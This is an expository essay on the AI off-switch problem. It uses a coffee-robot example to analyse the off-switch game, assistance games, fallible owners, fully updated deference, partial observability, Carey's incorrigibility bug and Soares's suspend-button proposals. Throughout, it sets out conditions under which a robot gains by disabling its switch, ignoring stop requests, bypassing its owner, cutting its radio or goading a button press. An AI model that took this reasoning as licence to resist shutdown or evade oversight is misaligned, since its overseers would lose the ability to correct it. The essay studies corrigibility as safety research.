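The game has two players, a human and a robot, and both want the best result for the human. The robot is considering a single action, such as delivering a cup of coffee. The action is worth *U* to the human, where *U* can be positive or negative. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. If the robot is off, the result is worth 0.

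The robot moves first and has three options:

- **Act at once.** The robot goes ahead without giving the human a chance to intervene, for example by disabling its off switch first. The result is worth *U*.
- **Switch itself off.** The result is worth 0.
- **Wait.** The robot tells the human what it would like to do and leaves the switch working. The human then either switches it off, for a result of 0, or lets it go ahead, for a result of *U*.

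Suppose that the human always decides correctly, letting the robot go ahead if *U* is positive and switching it off if *U* is negative. Waiting then produces whichever is larger, *U* or 0. Acting at once always produces *U*, and switching off always produces 0, so neither can beat waiting. This is true for every value that *U* might have, so it is also true on average:

expected value of max(*U*, 0) ≥ max(expected value of *U*, 0)

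Here "max" means the larger of the two numbers in the brackets. The left side is what the robot expects from waiting, and the right side is what it expects from the better of its other two options.

### Coffee for a guest

Suppose the owner asks the robot to take a cup of coffee to a guest. If the guest is awake, the coffee is worth +1 to the owner. If the guest is asleep, the robot will wake them, which is worth −3. The robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the guest is asleep. The owner knows whether the guest is asleep.

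| Robot's choice | Guest awake (90%) | Guest asleep (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +1 | −3 | 0.6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | +1 (owner lets it go ahead) | 0 (owner switches it off) | 0.9 |

The robot expects delivering the coffee to be a good idea, but leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.3 points more on average than acting at once, because it removes a 10% chance of losing 3 points. Resisting shutdown therefore lowers the robot's expected score by 0.3. With a fixed objective, the robot gained from disabling the switch whenever doing so carried no penalty.

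The advantage depends on how sure the robot is:

| Chance that the guest is asleep | Act at once | Wait | Advantage of waiting over the robot's next-best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | −3 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot is certain whether the guest is awake or asleep, it gains nothing by waiting, because it already knows what the owner will decide. It has no reason to disable the switch, but no reason to leave it working either, so the slightest inconvenience in waiting would be enough for it to act alone.

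The advantage peaks at 25% because acting and switching off are equally good at that point, so the robot gains the most from consulting an owner who knows which is right. Above 25%, a robot that couldn't consult the owner would switch itself off, so the owner helps by telling it when the coffee is worth delivering.

Uncertainty gives the robot a positive reason to leave the switch alone only if the robot thinks the owner might want it to stop but might also want it to go ahead. Suppose the robot knows the guest is awake but can't tell whether the coffee is worth +1 or +5. The owner will let it go ahead in both cases, so waiting is worth the same as acting.

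The value of asking also depends on how bad a mistake would be. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from *Human Compatible* in which an assistant could book an expensive hotel for its user. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, all values equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Neth then changes the range to between −10 and 90, which makes the assistant 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Asking is now only slightly better, at 40.5 compared with 40. The coffee robot is also 90% sure, but waiting is worth 50% more than acting at once, because waking the guest is three times as bad as a welcome coffee is good.

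### Why reaching for the switch is evidence

When the owner reaches for the switch, the robot can infer that the guest is asleep, because an owner who decides correctly would otherwise have let it deliver the coffee. The expected value of delivering the coffee then drops from 0.6 to −3, so if the robot could still resist, it would expect to lose 3 by doing so.

This is a large improvement on the reply about low stakes, which was much weaker after a stop request than before one. When the robot is uncertain about human wishes, the request makes it more willing to stop.

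The robot responds this way only because the owner's decision depends on *U*. *The Off-Switch Game* contrasts the human with lightning, which might also switch the robot off. Suppose lightning does so one time in ten, whether or not the guest is asleep. Staying exposed to it is then worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, which is less than the 0.6 the robot would get with protection. The owner also switches the robot off one time in ten, but always on the right occasions, which raises the value to 0.9. So such a robot might well protect itself from lightning but leave its off switch alone.

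Like the lightning, the "human" in Russell's toy MDP switches the robot off with some fixed probability, regardless of whether fetching the coffee is a good idea. Even a well-meaning robot would do best to protect itself from such a human, if nothing else in its goal counted against doing so. The result is different in the off-switch game partly because the human there has a good reason for pressing the switch.

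Uncertainty has no effect on a robot that can't learn anything more about what people want. Such a robot can replace the two possible values of the coffee, +1 and −3, with their expected value, 0.6, and act as if it were certain of that figure. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell therefore describes the main difference between this approach and the standard model as the flow of preference information from people to the machine while it is running. A robot that was uncertain about the guest but learned nothing from the owner's shouts would be no safer than the original coffee robot.

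The theorem is closely related to a general result about information. Neth explains that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility can never expect to do worse by getting free information before making a decision. Good's result has its own conditions, including that people are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. In the off-switch game, the information is the owner's decision, from which the robot can learn whether *U* is above or below zero without needing to know why.

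### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small example of an *assistance game*, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while still learning what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) first defined these games, under the name in its title. The definition extends a Markov decision process to two players, a human and a robot, who receive the same reward at each step. The reward depends on θ (theta), one or more numbers describing what the human cares about. Only the human can see θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches what the human does.

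A robot can aim to satisfy a person's desires without sharing them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that people's behaviour often reveals a desire for coffee, but nobody wants a robot that desires coffee for itself. The robot's goal is for the person to get what they want. In one sense that goal never changes, but it isn't a fixed objective as defined earlier, because what the goal requires is always open to correction.

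The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. Making coffee as efficiently as possible while the robot watches is a poor lesson. It would be better for the person to explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and for the robot to ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

In another of the paper's examples, a person benefits from making a small sacrifice to teach a robot their preferences. The person makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. But a robot that inferred a strong preference from this would make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but the robot can infer that they value the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

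In an assistance game, the off switch is one of many sources of evidence about human preferences. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts choices, commands, requests, permissions and even inaction as such evidence. "Fetch me a coffee" and "stop!" are therefore the same kind of evidence, and the second can overrule the first because it is more recent and more specific.

Russell also expects a robot in an assistance game to be generally "minimally invasive", avoiding changes to things whose value to people it doesn't know. In the drastic version of the coffee argument, such a robot would have a reason not to use a Taser on a queue of customers even if it had never learned how people feel about Tasers, because the customers might mind a great deal.

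Researchers are still developing the framework. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), for example, gives efficient methods that let a person and an assistant both learn to do nearly as well as possible over repeated interactions.

### What a small errand leaves uncertain

A request for coffee is good evidence that somebody wants coffee, but the robot can still be uncertain whether delivering this cup, now, by this route, is a good idea.

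The robot may be wrong about whether anyone wants the coffee, as with the sleeping guest, and this is more likely if nobody has asked for it. The Future of Life Institute describes a robot that watches someone's morning routine, learns how much they value coffee, and makes it without being asked. That robot has more reason to leave its switch alone than one that has just been asked for coffee, because a habit is weaker evidence than a request of what the person wants today.

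The request also leaves out how much the coffee is worth. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell says that asking someone to fetch coffee means you would, on the whole, rather have coffee than not. It doesn't mean they should fetch it "at all costs", such as by emptying your bank account or walking 300 miles across a desert. In *To benefit humans, the best AI is a ‘naive’ AI*, an interview with the Finnish research institute HIIT, he also says you don't have to specify that the cup shouldn't cost a thousand euros.

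A thousand euros is an easy case, because any robot that knew much about people would turn back. Uncertainty about what the owner would pay matters more when the price is less extreme. Suppose the robot thinks its owner would pay between $2 and $10 for the coffee, with every figure equally likely, and the café charges $4. Buying it at once is worth $2 to the owner on average. Asking first is worth $2.25, because the owner will say no in the one case in four where the coffee is worth less than $4 to them. If the café charges $9, buying it at once would lose the owner $3 on average, so the robot should turn back unless it can ask. Asking is worth only about 6 cents, because the owner will say no seven times in eight.

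Finally, the wish may change during the errand. Russell's example on the podcast is a passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport and then hears that their child is in hospital. A wish can also change during a ten-minute coffee errand. Suppose the robot is certain that the guest is awake when it sets out, but there is a 1% chance each minute that they fall asleep and stay asleep. By the time the coffee arrives, there is a 9.6% chance that they are asleep. If the owner would notice and could call the robot back, leaving the switch working is worth 0.096 × 3, or about 0.29. So a robot that is certain at the start can still have a reason to leave its switch alone, if it realises that it may not be certain later.

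The guest's nap has changed the facts but not the owner's underlying preferences. The owner wanted all along for the guest to have coffee if awake and to be left alone if asleep. This matters because the 2016 definition assumes that θ stays the same throughout the game. In *If We Succeed*, Russell treats deeper changes in what people care about as an unsolved problem, and asks whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the same person in 2035, a question that a ten-minute errand hardly raises.

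The robot has fewer ways to be wrong about a small errand like fetching coffee than about running a power grid, so its incentive to leave the switch alone may be quite weak. In the example, that incentive falls to 0.03 when the robot is 99% sure. But the reply also relies on a person who can judge the robot's plan correctly, which suits small errands, because people are much better at judging whether they want a cup of coffee than whether a 30-year energy plan is sound.

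### What the theorem proves

*The Off-Switch Game* proves that if the human follows the correct policy, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off. If the robot also assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative, waiting is strictly better than both. In later summaries, Russell says that an uncertain robot has a "non-negative" incentive to let people switch it off. This is accurate, but readers may miss that a non-negative incentive can be zero.

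The proof relies on several assumptions, most of which Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, set out explicitly:

- **The robot and the human have the same goal.** The robot cares about *U* and nothing else. If it also wanted a little coffee-fetching for its own sake, it might go ahead when the owner would rather it didn't.
- **The human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and decides correctly.** The robot must also expect this, because its choice depends on what it believes the human will do.
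- **Waiting is free.** The coffee is worth the same whether or not the robot gets permission first.
- **Both players understand the game.** The robot knows that the human is responding to its proposal, for example, and isn't just tidying up near the switch.
- **There is only one decision.** The robot gives up no later opportunities by letting the human switch it off.

The proof also requires the robot to choose by expected utility. But it doesn't require *U* to be large, so it applies to fetching a cup of coffee as well as to more important tasks.

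The result also holds when the game is set up differently from the original paper. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a version in which the robot first learns about the human from past choices, using a standard machine-learning method that attaches a margin of error to each estimate. If the robot is switched off, the human gets whatever they would have chosen without its help, which needn't be worth zero. If the human decides correctly, deferring is always the best choice for an uncertain robot and as good as any other for a certain one. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't build assistants that produce only a single best guess about what someone wants.

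Russell goes further on his slide and calls the robot "provably beneficial". The off-switch theorem doesn't establish that, since it covers only one decision about one action. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists a separate result that, under certain assumptions about its initial beliefs, a robot solving an assistance game does people no harm on balance. Neither result explains how to train a machine to have this goal.

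The theorem shows that the coffee argument depends on the robot's goal being fixed. A robot that is trying to help, is unsure how, and trusts its owner's judgement has no reason to disable the switch, even though it still can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. But owners sometimes press the wrong button, and a robot that takes this into account may have a reason to resist. The theorem also doesn't show that uncertainty is the only way to make a robot leave its switch alone, because designers could instead give it a goal that includes obeying stop requests for their own sake.

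## Where the uncertainty reply fails

If the owner can make mistakes, an uncertain robot has to weigh the owner's mistakes against its own, and sometimes it will do better by disabling the switch.

### Owners who make mistakes

Suppose the owner decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether the guest is awake or asleep. If the robot waits, it now gains 1 only when the guest is awake and the owner rightly lets it go ahead. It loses 3 when the guest is asleep and the owner wrongly lets it go ahead:

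value of waiting = 0.9 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × *e* × 3 = 0.9 − 1.2*e*

Acting at once is still worth 0.6, so waiting is better only if *e* is below 0.25. Waiting is worth 0.78 if the owner is wrong one time in ten, but only 0.54 if the owner is wrong three times in ten.

The limit gets much stricter as the robot becomes more confident:

| Chance that the guest is asleep | Act at once | Wait | The robot waits if *e* is below |
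|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.9 − 1.2*e* | 25% |
| 1% | 0.96 | 0.99 − 1.02*e* | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.996 | 0.999 − 1.002*e* | 0.3% |
| 0% | 1 | 1 − *e* | 0% |

In the last row, the robot won't wait for any owner who could make a mistake, as *The Off-Switch Game* proves for a fixed objective. Benavoli and colleagues prove that in their version, too, a robot helping a person who sometimes errs defers only if it is uncertain, and even then not always. In their 1,000 simulated games, in which the robot learned from 30 error-prone choices, a robot that kept only its best guess about the person's wishes never deferred.

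The same limit determines what the robot does after a stop request. Suppose it is 99% sure that the guest is awake, and the owner is wrong 5% of the time. A shout of "stop!" is then about five times as likely to be wrong as right. The shout makes the robot less confident that the guest is awake, but carrying on is still worth 0.36 on average, so it carries on.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a more general formula. The robot needs five numbers: the chance that its action is good, the action's average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each of those cases. Waiting is worth

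(chance good × chance the human allows it × value if good) + (chance bad × chance the human allows it × value if bad)

Benavoli and colleagues object that it is unrealistic for Wängberg and colleagues to represent an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise their own utility. But with only two options, the wrong choice is also the worst one. A bigger limitation is that the formula multiplies averages, so it is exact only if the human is as likely to misjudge a hugely valuable action as a barely worthwhile one. *The Off-Switch Game* uses a more plausible model in which people mostly err when little is at stake.

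An owner who too often stops good deliveries gives the robot a reason to disable its switch, but one who merely fails to stop bad ones does not. If the owner wrongly allows a bad delivery, the robot has lost nothing by waiting, because it would have made that delivery anyway. If the owner wrongly stops a good delivery, the guest misses a coffee. In the first row of the table, even an owner who catches every bad delivery isn't worth waiting for if they also stop more than a third of the good ones. Similarly, *Human Control* (2023) lists assumptions under which an uncertain assistant will always shut down when a vigilant person would want it to, and one of them is that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily.

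You could answer that a robot *should* sometimes overrule people. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch. In the arithmetic above, too, if the robot's probabilities are right, it ignores the owner only when doing so gives the owner a better result on average.

Owners can also repeat themselves. If each "stop!" has an independent 5% chance of being a mistake, the robot that ignored the first shout will obey the second, because it now thinks there is a 78% chance that the guest is asleep. Repetition helps with slips of the tongue or finger, but not if the owner shouts twice because of a single false belief about the guest.

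### Learning until there is nothing left to ask

As a robot works in the same home for months, its estimate of the chance that the coffee is unwelcome will fall, as it does down the rows of the table. If the owner is wrong 5% of the time, the robot waits when its estimate is 10% but has stopped waiting by the time its estimate reaches 1%, even though the owner is no less reliable than before.

This is the core of an objection called *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's response to Russell's group at Berkeley. If a robot defers only because it is uncertain, it will stop deferring once it has learned everything it can. A robot that foresees this may not defer even at the start, because it would do better to stay on, finish learning and then act on what it has learned.

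*The Off-Switch Game* concedes part of this. In its model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

For example, suppose the robot can check on the guest. After checking, it misjudges whether the guest is asleep in 2% of cases, while the owner is wrong in 10%. Waiting for the owner is worth 0.78. Checking and deciding alone is worth 0.9 − 1.2 × 0.02, or 0.876. If the owner might switch the robot off before it has checked, the robot has a reason to disable the switch first, even though it is still uncertain and cares only about what the owner wants.

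But the owner also does better on average with the robot that looks for itself. If learning leads the robot to the truth, it ends up knowing what the owner wants, and the owner loses little when it stops deferring. The objection is serious only if the robot becomes confident of something false, which is also when people most need the switch.

Designers could try to keep the robot unsure deliberately. *The Off-Switch Game* tests this by making a simulated robot less confident than its evidence warrants. The robot becomes more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it can choose from more actions. A coffee robot that never learned its owner's habits would be easy to stop, but the owner would have to keep telling it how to handle the coffee.

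### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is but certain that people want the paperclips. A coffee robot could similarly be unsure whether the guest takes milk but certain that they want coffee. If someone shouts "stop!", this robot may conclude that it has the milk wrong or that the shout was a mistake, but it will not conclude that the guest is asleep and doesn't want coffee.

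The error can also be one of degree. Suppose the guest is asleep 10% of the time, but the robot's initial estimate, or *prior*, is 0.1%. If the owner is wrong 5% of the time, waiting has a true average value of 0.84, but the robot delivers the coffee without waiting, which has a true average value of 0.6. If its prior is exactly zero, no number of shouts will change its estimate, because it will attribute every one to human error.

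*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a single bug makes an AI system disobey. The system can take a safe action, worth 1 to a person, or a risky one, worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability. The person knows which and can give the system orders. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the system reads the −50 as +54. A system with this bug expects to gain from the risky action whatever the person wants, so it ignores their orders.

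Half of the faulty systems, or 5% of all systems, therefore cause a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no other case is worth more than 2, the average is negative however skilfully the person gives orders. Adding an instruction to shut down makes no difference because, by the faulty system's estimate, following it has no advantage.

Hard-coding the response does help, because the system then shuts down on command without first deciding whether to. The person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it heads for the risky one, which gives an average result of 0.9. But if the system can find a route to the risky action that avoids the point where the command works, a faulty system will take that route, and the average is negative again.

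Carey also considers a safeguard that Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether its model would have predicted those orders. If the predictions are poor, it defers to the human from then on. Carey's counterexample is a robot that treats two different actions as one. In the coffee case, these might be "switch off" and "stand by". Its predictions would look perfect during the trial, and afterwards it would keep standing by whenever its owner told it to switch off.

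A defender of the uncertainty approach can fairly say that a bad enough bug will break any design. Carey accepts that some part of the system has to work, but wants that part to be small. For the off-switch theorem to apply, the robot needs the right prior, the right account of what people might value and the right way of interpreting their actions. Carey would rather rely on a simple shutdown module that engineers could check rigorously and that would work even if the rest of the system were badly wrong.

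The disagreement is partly about what an off switch is for. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that these robots treat shutdown as evidence about what people want, with Milli and colleagues on one side and Carey on the other. Weighing that evidence makes sense if the switch is a way to give a sound robot new information, but if it is a last resort for a broken robot, the robot would be weighing the evidence with the judgement that has failed.

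### When the robot knows something the owner doesn't

Garber and colleagues drop the assumption that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In their partially observable off-switch game, a robot may avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational and has exactly the same goals as the robot.

In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant obtains some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The results of running it are:

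| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks first, the person has to answer without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code would be worth −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0, it would be worth +2 on average, so they agree. Always asking is worth 1 on average.

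But these answers are wrong for legacy code, because the person refuses when the code would work and agrees when it would fail. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking, for an average of +1, and asks only about modern code, for an average of +2.5. This raises the overall average to 1.75, and no other strategy does as well. The best strategy therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though neither player has made a mistake.

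The assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't, and it never needs to defer if the person knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues show that an assistant can defer less to a better-informed person. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, an assistant always asks a person who knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person learns the full number, the average result improves from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant asks about only one of the two types of code. The person can then infer from whether the assistant asks which type it has, and a better-informed person can make more use of that hint.

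The obvious remedy is for the assistant to share what it knows. If it can report everything it has observed, always deferring is again one of the best strategies. Partial reports are less dependable, and Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the assistant one extra message to choose from makes it switch from always deferring to hardly ever deferring.

This objection seems weak in the coffee example. The robot can report most of what it learns at the café in one sentence, such as "they only have oat milk", and the owner can answer in a word. The objection would be much stronger for an agent that had read 10,000 files and had to summarise them for someone in a hurry.

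*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers another answer, an agent with separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task, where each strictly outranks the next. The paper proves that such an agent accepts shutdown in a single round of the partially observable game. In the file example, the agent would presumably always ask and accept an average of 1. But it defers because deference is its highest priority, so the result does not show that uncertainty alone is enough.

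### Robots that would rather not know

Neth argues that the comparison with Good's theorem about free information relies on strong assumptions about how the robot reasons, and that real AI systems may not satisfy them.

One assumption is that the robot maximises expected utility. Designers might prefer a robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or one that uses ranges of probabilities when it has too little evidence for precise ones. Both kinds of agent sometimes turn down free information. The first kind does so because evidence can mislead it, and it gives extra weight to that danger.

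For example, suppose that in a version of the coffee case there is a 25% chance that the guest is asleep, and the owner is wrong 25% of the time. Waiting is worth 0.375 on average, so an ordinary expected-utility maximiser waits. A cautious robot might instead start from the worst result, −3, and add each possible improvement multiplied by the *square* of its probability. Waiting gives it a 93.75% chance of getting at least 0 and a 56.25% chance of getting +1, so it values waiting at −3 + 3 × 0.9375² + 1 × 0.5625², or about −0.05. Switching itself off is worth 0, so it does that without listening to the owner.

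In this example, Neth's objection leads to a timid robot rather than a defiant one. Acting at once is worth −0.75 to the cautious robot, so it has no reason to disable the switch to deliver the coffee. The robot is no longer guaranteed to defer, but the resulting failure, a robot that is off when its owner might have wanted coffee, is fairly harmless.

A second assumption is that the robot is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth gives two reasons to doubt this: perfect updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical machine can malfunction, as a sufficiently advanced robot would realise. If the robot allows for even a small chance of drawing the wrong conclusion from the owner's answer, not asking can be rational. This matters less if the off switch simply cuts the power, because the robot doesn't have to interpret anything. But it can still assign some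 chance to the owner pressing the switch by mistake.

Neth's other argument is about such mistakes, and it distinguishes *learning* from *deferring*. When the hotel assistant was 90% sure of its user's wishes, asking her was better than booking at once by only 0.5. If the chance that her answer is misleading exceeds about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking. The coffee robot was also 90% sure, but deferring remained better for it up to an error rate of 25%. The thresholds differ because an unwanted hotel leaves the user only 5 worse off on average, while a welcome one leaves her 45 better off, so wrongly cancelling a booking is much worse than wrongly making one.

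With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, the assistant would still value hearing what the user thinks, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. An assistant can therefore value information about people's wishes and still ignore their instructions.

People can give misleading answers by mistake, but they also lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves. Benavoli and colleagues add a subtler case, in which a person has to choose between options they can't compare. The person may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and a robot that assumes they have a single consistent ranking will interpret this as unreliability. The robot could then defer less to an owner whose honest answers waver between wanting coffee and wanting to sleep better.

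Neth concludes that the result depends on the robot's prior, which is presumably as hard for designers to get right as the reward function it was supposed to replace. Neth argues that even if the robot rarely failed to defer, a single failure could do lasting harm if the robot were making an irreversible change, such as a climate fix that turned the sky orange. That argument is weak for a task like fetching coffee, but Neth also says that nobody has given good reasons to expect such failures to be rare, and this applies to small tasks too.

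### A familiar errand

A routine errand produces the confidence that weakens deference. Suppose a robot has brought its owner coffee every morning for years, and the coffee is unwelcome only one time in 500.

Asking for permission each day would be worth at most 0.006 of a cup. If each minute of delay is as bad as losing 0.01 of a cup, the robot won't wait more than 36 seconds for an answer. Benavoli and colleagues prove the limiting case, in which a robot that is already certain never asks for permission when asking has any downside.

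But setting out without asking isn't shutdown resistance. The off-switch game treats acting without permission and disabling the switch as one option, whereas a real robot can go straight to the café and leave its switch working. This adds no delay and is what most owners would want. The inconvenience of asking is therefore a good objection to the game as a model of small errands, but it gives the robot no reason to interfere with its switch.

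Competition can also reduce the value of waiting. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether agents that would each defer on their own still do so when they interact. Suppose two robots want the last cup of coffee for different guests. In the original example, where the guest is asleep 10% of the time and the owner never errs, waiting is worth 0.9. If there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other robot will take the cup in the meantime, waiting is worth less than the 0.6 the first robot would get by acting at once. If each robot expects the other to reason this way, neither will wait.

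Human error is the most important objection here. If the morning coffee is unwelcome one time in 500, the robot has a reason to disable its off switch once the owner's error rate exceeds 0.6%. An owner could easily press the wrong button that often.

With an error rate of 1%, the robot gains only 0.004 of a cup by disabling the switch, so almost any penalty for tampering would prevent it. Ignoring a stop request gains it about 0.34 of a cup. A robot with a fixed objective would gain nearly a whole cup by ignoring the request, so uncertainty removes about two thirds of the incentive. Thorstad points out that different responses to shutdown may be desirable in different circumstances. An owner who pressed the button by accident might be glad that the robot carried on, but one who meant to press it would have to repeat the request.

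## The reply that the stop request can be built into the goal

A robot that defers only because it is uncertain may ignore an owner it thinks is mistaken. Designers could instead write the stop request into the goal.

LeCun thought any competent designer would do something like this. In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms, and rather incompetent to leave themselves no way to add more later. He compared Russell's warning to pointing out that cars without brakes would kill people, when nobody builds cars that way.

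Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that choose content to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the exchange. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook's designers had given the wrong objective to a platform that wasn't especially clever but reached billions of people for hours a day.

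In the Facebook example, the designers made the mistake Russell describes and then corrected it, as LeCun expected. But they could correct it easily because the software did nothing to stop them. A coffee robot with a fixed objective would have a reason to resist an engineer who wanted to make it fetch tea. The comparison with brakes has the same weakness, because a car gains nothing when its brakes fail. LeCun's reply therefore depends on whether anyone can write a safeguard that the robot has no reason to get around.

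### Whether understanding the request is enough

*Fetch The Coffee!*, a forum post responding to the debate, argues that some safeguards might come with intelligence without anyone having to add them, which would strengthen LeCun's case.

The post contrasts two robots. The first is a simple machine with a cup holder on top, whose programmers have decided in advance what coffee is and how to deliver it. It might scald someone, but it couldn't plan to disable anyone. The second can handle requests it wasn't trained for, from "fetch the coffee" to "find a cure for Alzheimer's". It has to work out for itself that the coffee shouldn't be frozen, that it probably shouldn't travel via Timbuktu, and that downloading a picture of a cup doesn't count. The post argues that it would be odd for a machine to get all this right and then conclude that killing someone on the way still counted as success.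 Such a machine would presumably also understand "stop!"

One commenter replied that the danger comes from the goal the machine actually optimises. A machine that optimises some approximation of "satisfy requests" might fetch coffee exactly as its owner likes while engineering a new race of beings that constantly make easy requests.

The example is far-fetched, but the commenter is right that understanding a limit is different from valuing it. A con artist understands what the victim wants. A robot needs much the same knowledge of its owner's wishes to deceive the owner about the off switch as to obey. Still, as the post points out, designers don't have to define "stop" in code if the machine already knows what it means. They only have to make the machine care about it, and they have several ways of trying.

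### A suspend button in the objective

Soares considers adding an obvious safeguard term to the enchanted broom's goal. The broom would score by filling the cauldron if nobody has pressed a suspend button, and by being suspended if somebody has.

Suppose the coffee robot gets 1 point for delivering the coffee if nobody presses the stop button, and 1 point for being suspended if somebody does. Once somebody presses it, the robot scores 1 by stopping and 0 by walking on, so it stops. This removes the incentive to disobey, which most of the other replies don't do well.

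But the robot's expected score now depends on whether anyone presses the button. It has a 0.95 chance of scoring 1 by delivering the coffee, but if somebody presses the button, it can easily score 1 by being suspended. It therefore expects 0.05 more from a press, so it might alarm its owner to cause one. If the designers reduce the score for being suspended to 0.5, the robot still stops when somebody presses the button, because ignoring the press scores 0. But it now expects a higher score if nobody presses it. If there is a 5% chance of a press, disabling the button in advance raises the robot's expected score by 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.5), or 0.0225.

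Soares also points out that the robot might exploit loopholes in the definition of "suspended". It could set up a second machine to fetch the coffee and then switch itself off. This would protect its score in case it was wrong about whether anyone had pressed the button.

The natural fix is to make the two scores equal. To do this, the score for being suspended has to follow the robot's own estimate of how well it would otherwise have done. A fixed score of 0.95 would not work. In the earlier ten-step errand, the robot's chance of success was 0.90 at the start and 0.99 on the last step, so it would at first prefer being suspended to continuing uninterrupted, but would prefer continuing by the last step.

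If it does, the robot expects the same score however likely a press is:

(1 − *p*) × 0.95 + *p* × 0.95 = 0.95

Because the probability *p* has dropped out, the robot ranks its plans only by how well they would go if nobody pressed the button, just as it would if it were certain that nobody would. Soares notes that such a system won't deliberately tamper with the button, but will approve a software update that deletes the button's code as useless, or build helpers that ignore the button. The coffee robot would take a shortcut through a basement with no radio signal if this raised its chance of success from 0.95 to 0.951, even though nobody could stop it there.

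Soares wants a design that lets people switch between the two goals, gives the system no incentive to control which one is active, and gives it an incentive to keep the switch working. In 2017, he knew of no method that did all three. Lacking an incentive to keep the switch working matters less on a short errand than in a machine that rewrites its own software for years. The coffee robot could break its button by accident during its ten-minute errand, but the owner can check the button before the next one.

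### Valuing the request itself

Designers could also make the robot care about requests, as Thorstad's dog does when someone tells it to drop what it has found. To model this, Thorstad adds a step to the choice in Thornley's theorem, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about its shutdown button. The request becomes part of the agent's history. An agent that cares about people's wishes will then distinguish complying with a request from trying to get round it, even if everything afterwards is the same. This violates the theorem's assumption that, apart from the effects of tampering, the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button.

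A request also changes the agent's beliefs, and Thorstad adds that it does so more strongly if people can express how worried they are. As in the off-switch game, the change in beliefs may not stop a robot that thinks its owner is mistaken, but the change in what it values still can. In the earlier example, the robot was 99% sure the guest was awake, and its owner was wrong 5% of the time. After a shout of "stop!", the robot still expected to gain 0.36 by carrying on, but it would stop if it also counted defying a request as a loss of 0.4.

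Obeying stop requests doesn't by itself remove the incentive to prevent them, though. If the coffee robot cares only about not defying requests it has received, it can switch off its radio before leaving the office to avoid receiving any. On the figures used for Russell's toy problem, this still gains it 0.0475. Thorstad says a well-designed agent should also not try to prevent requests, so the agent would have to care about people's ability to make requests as well as the requests themselves.

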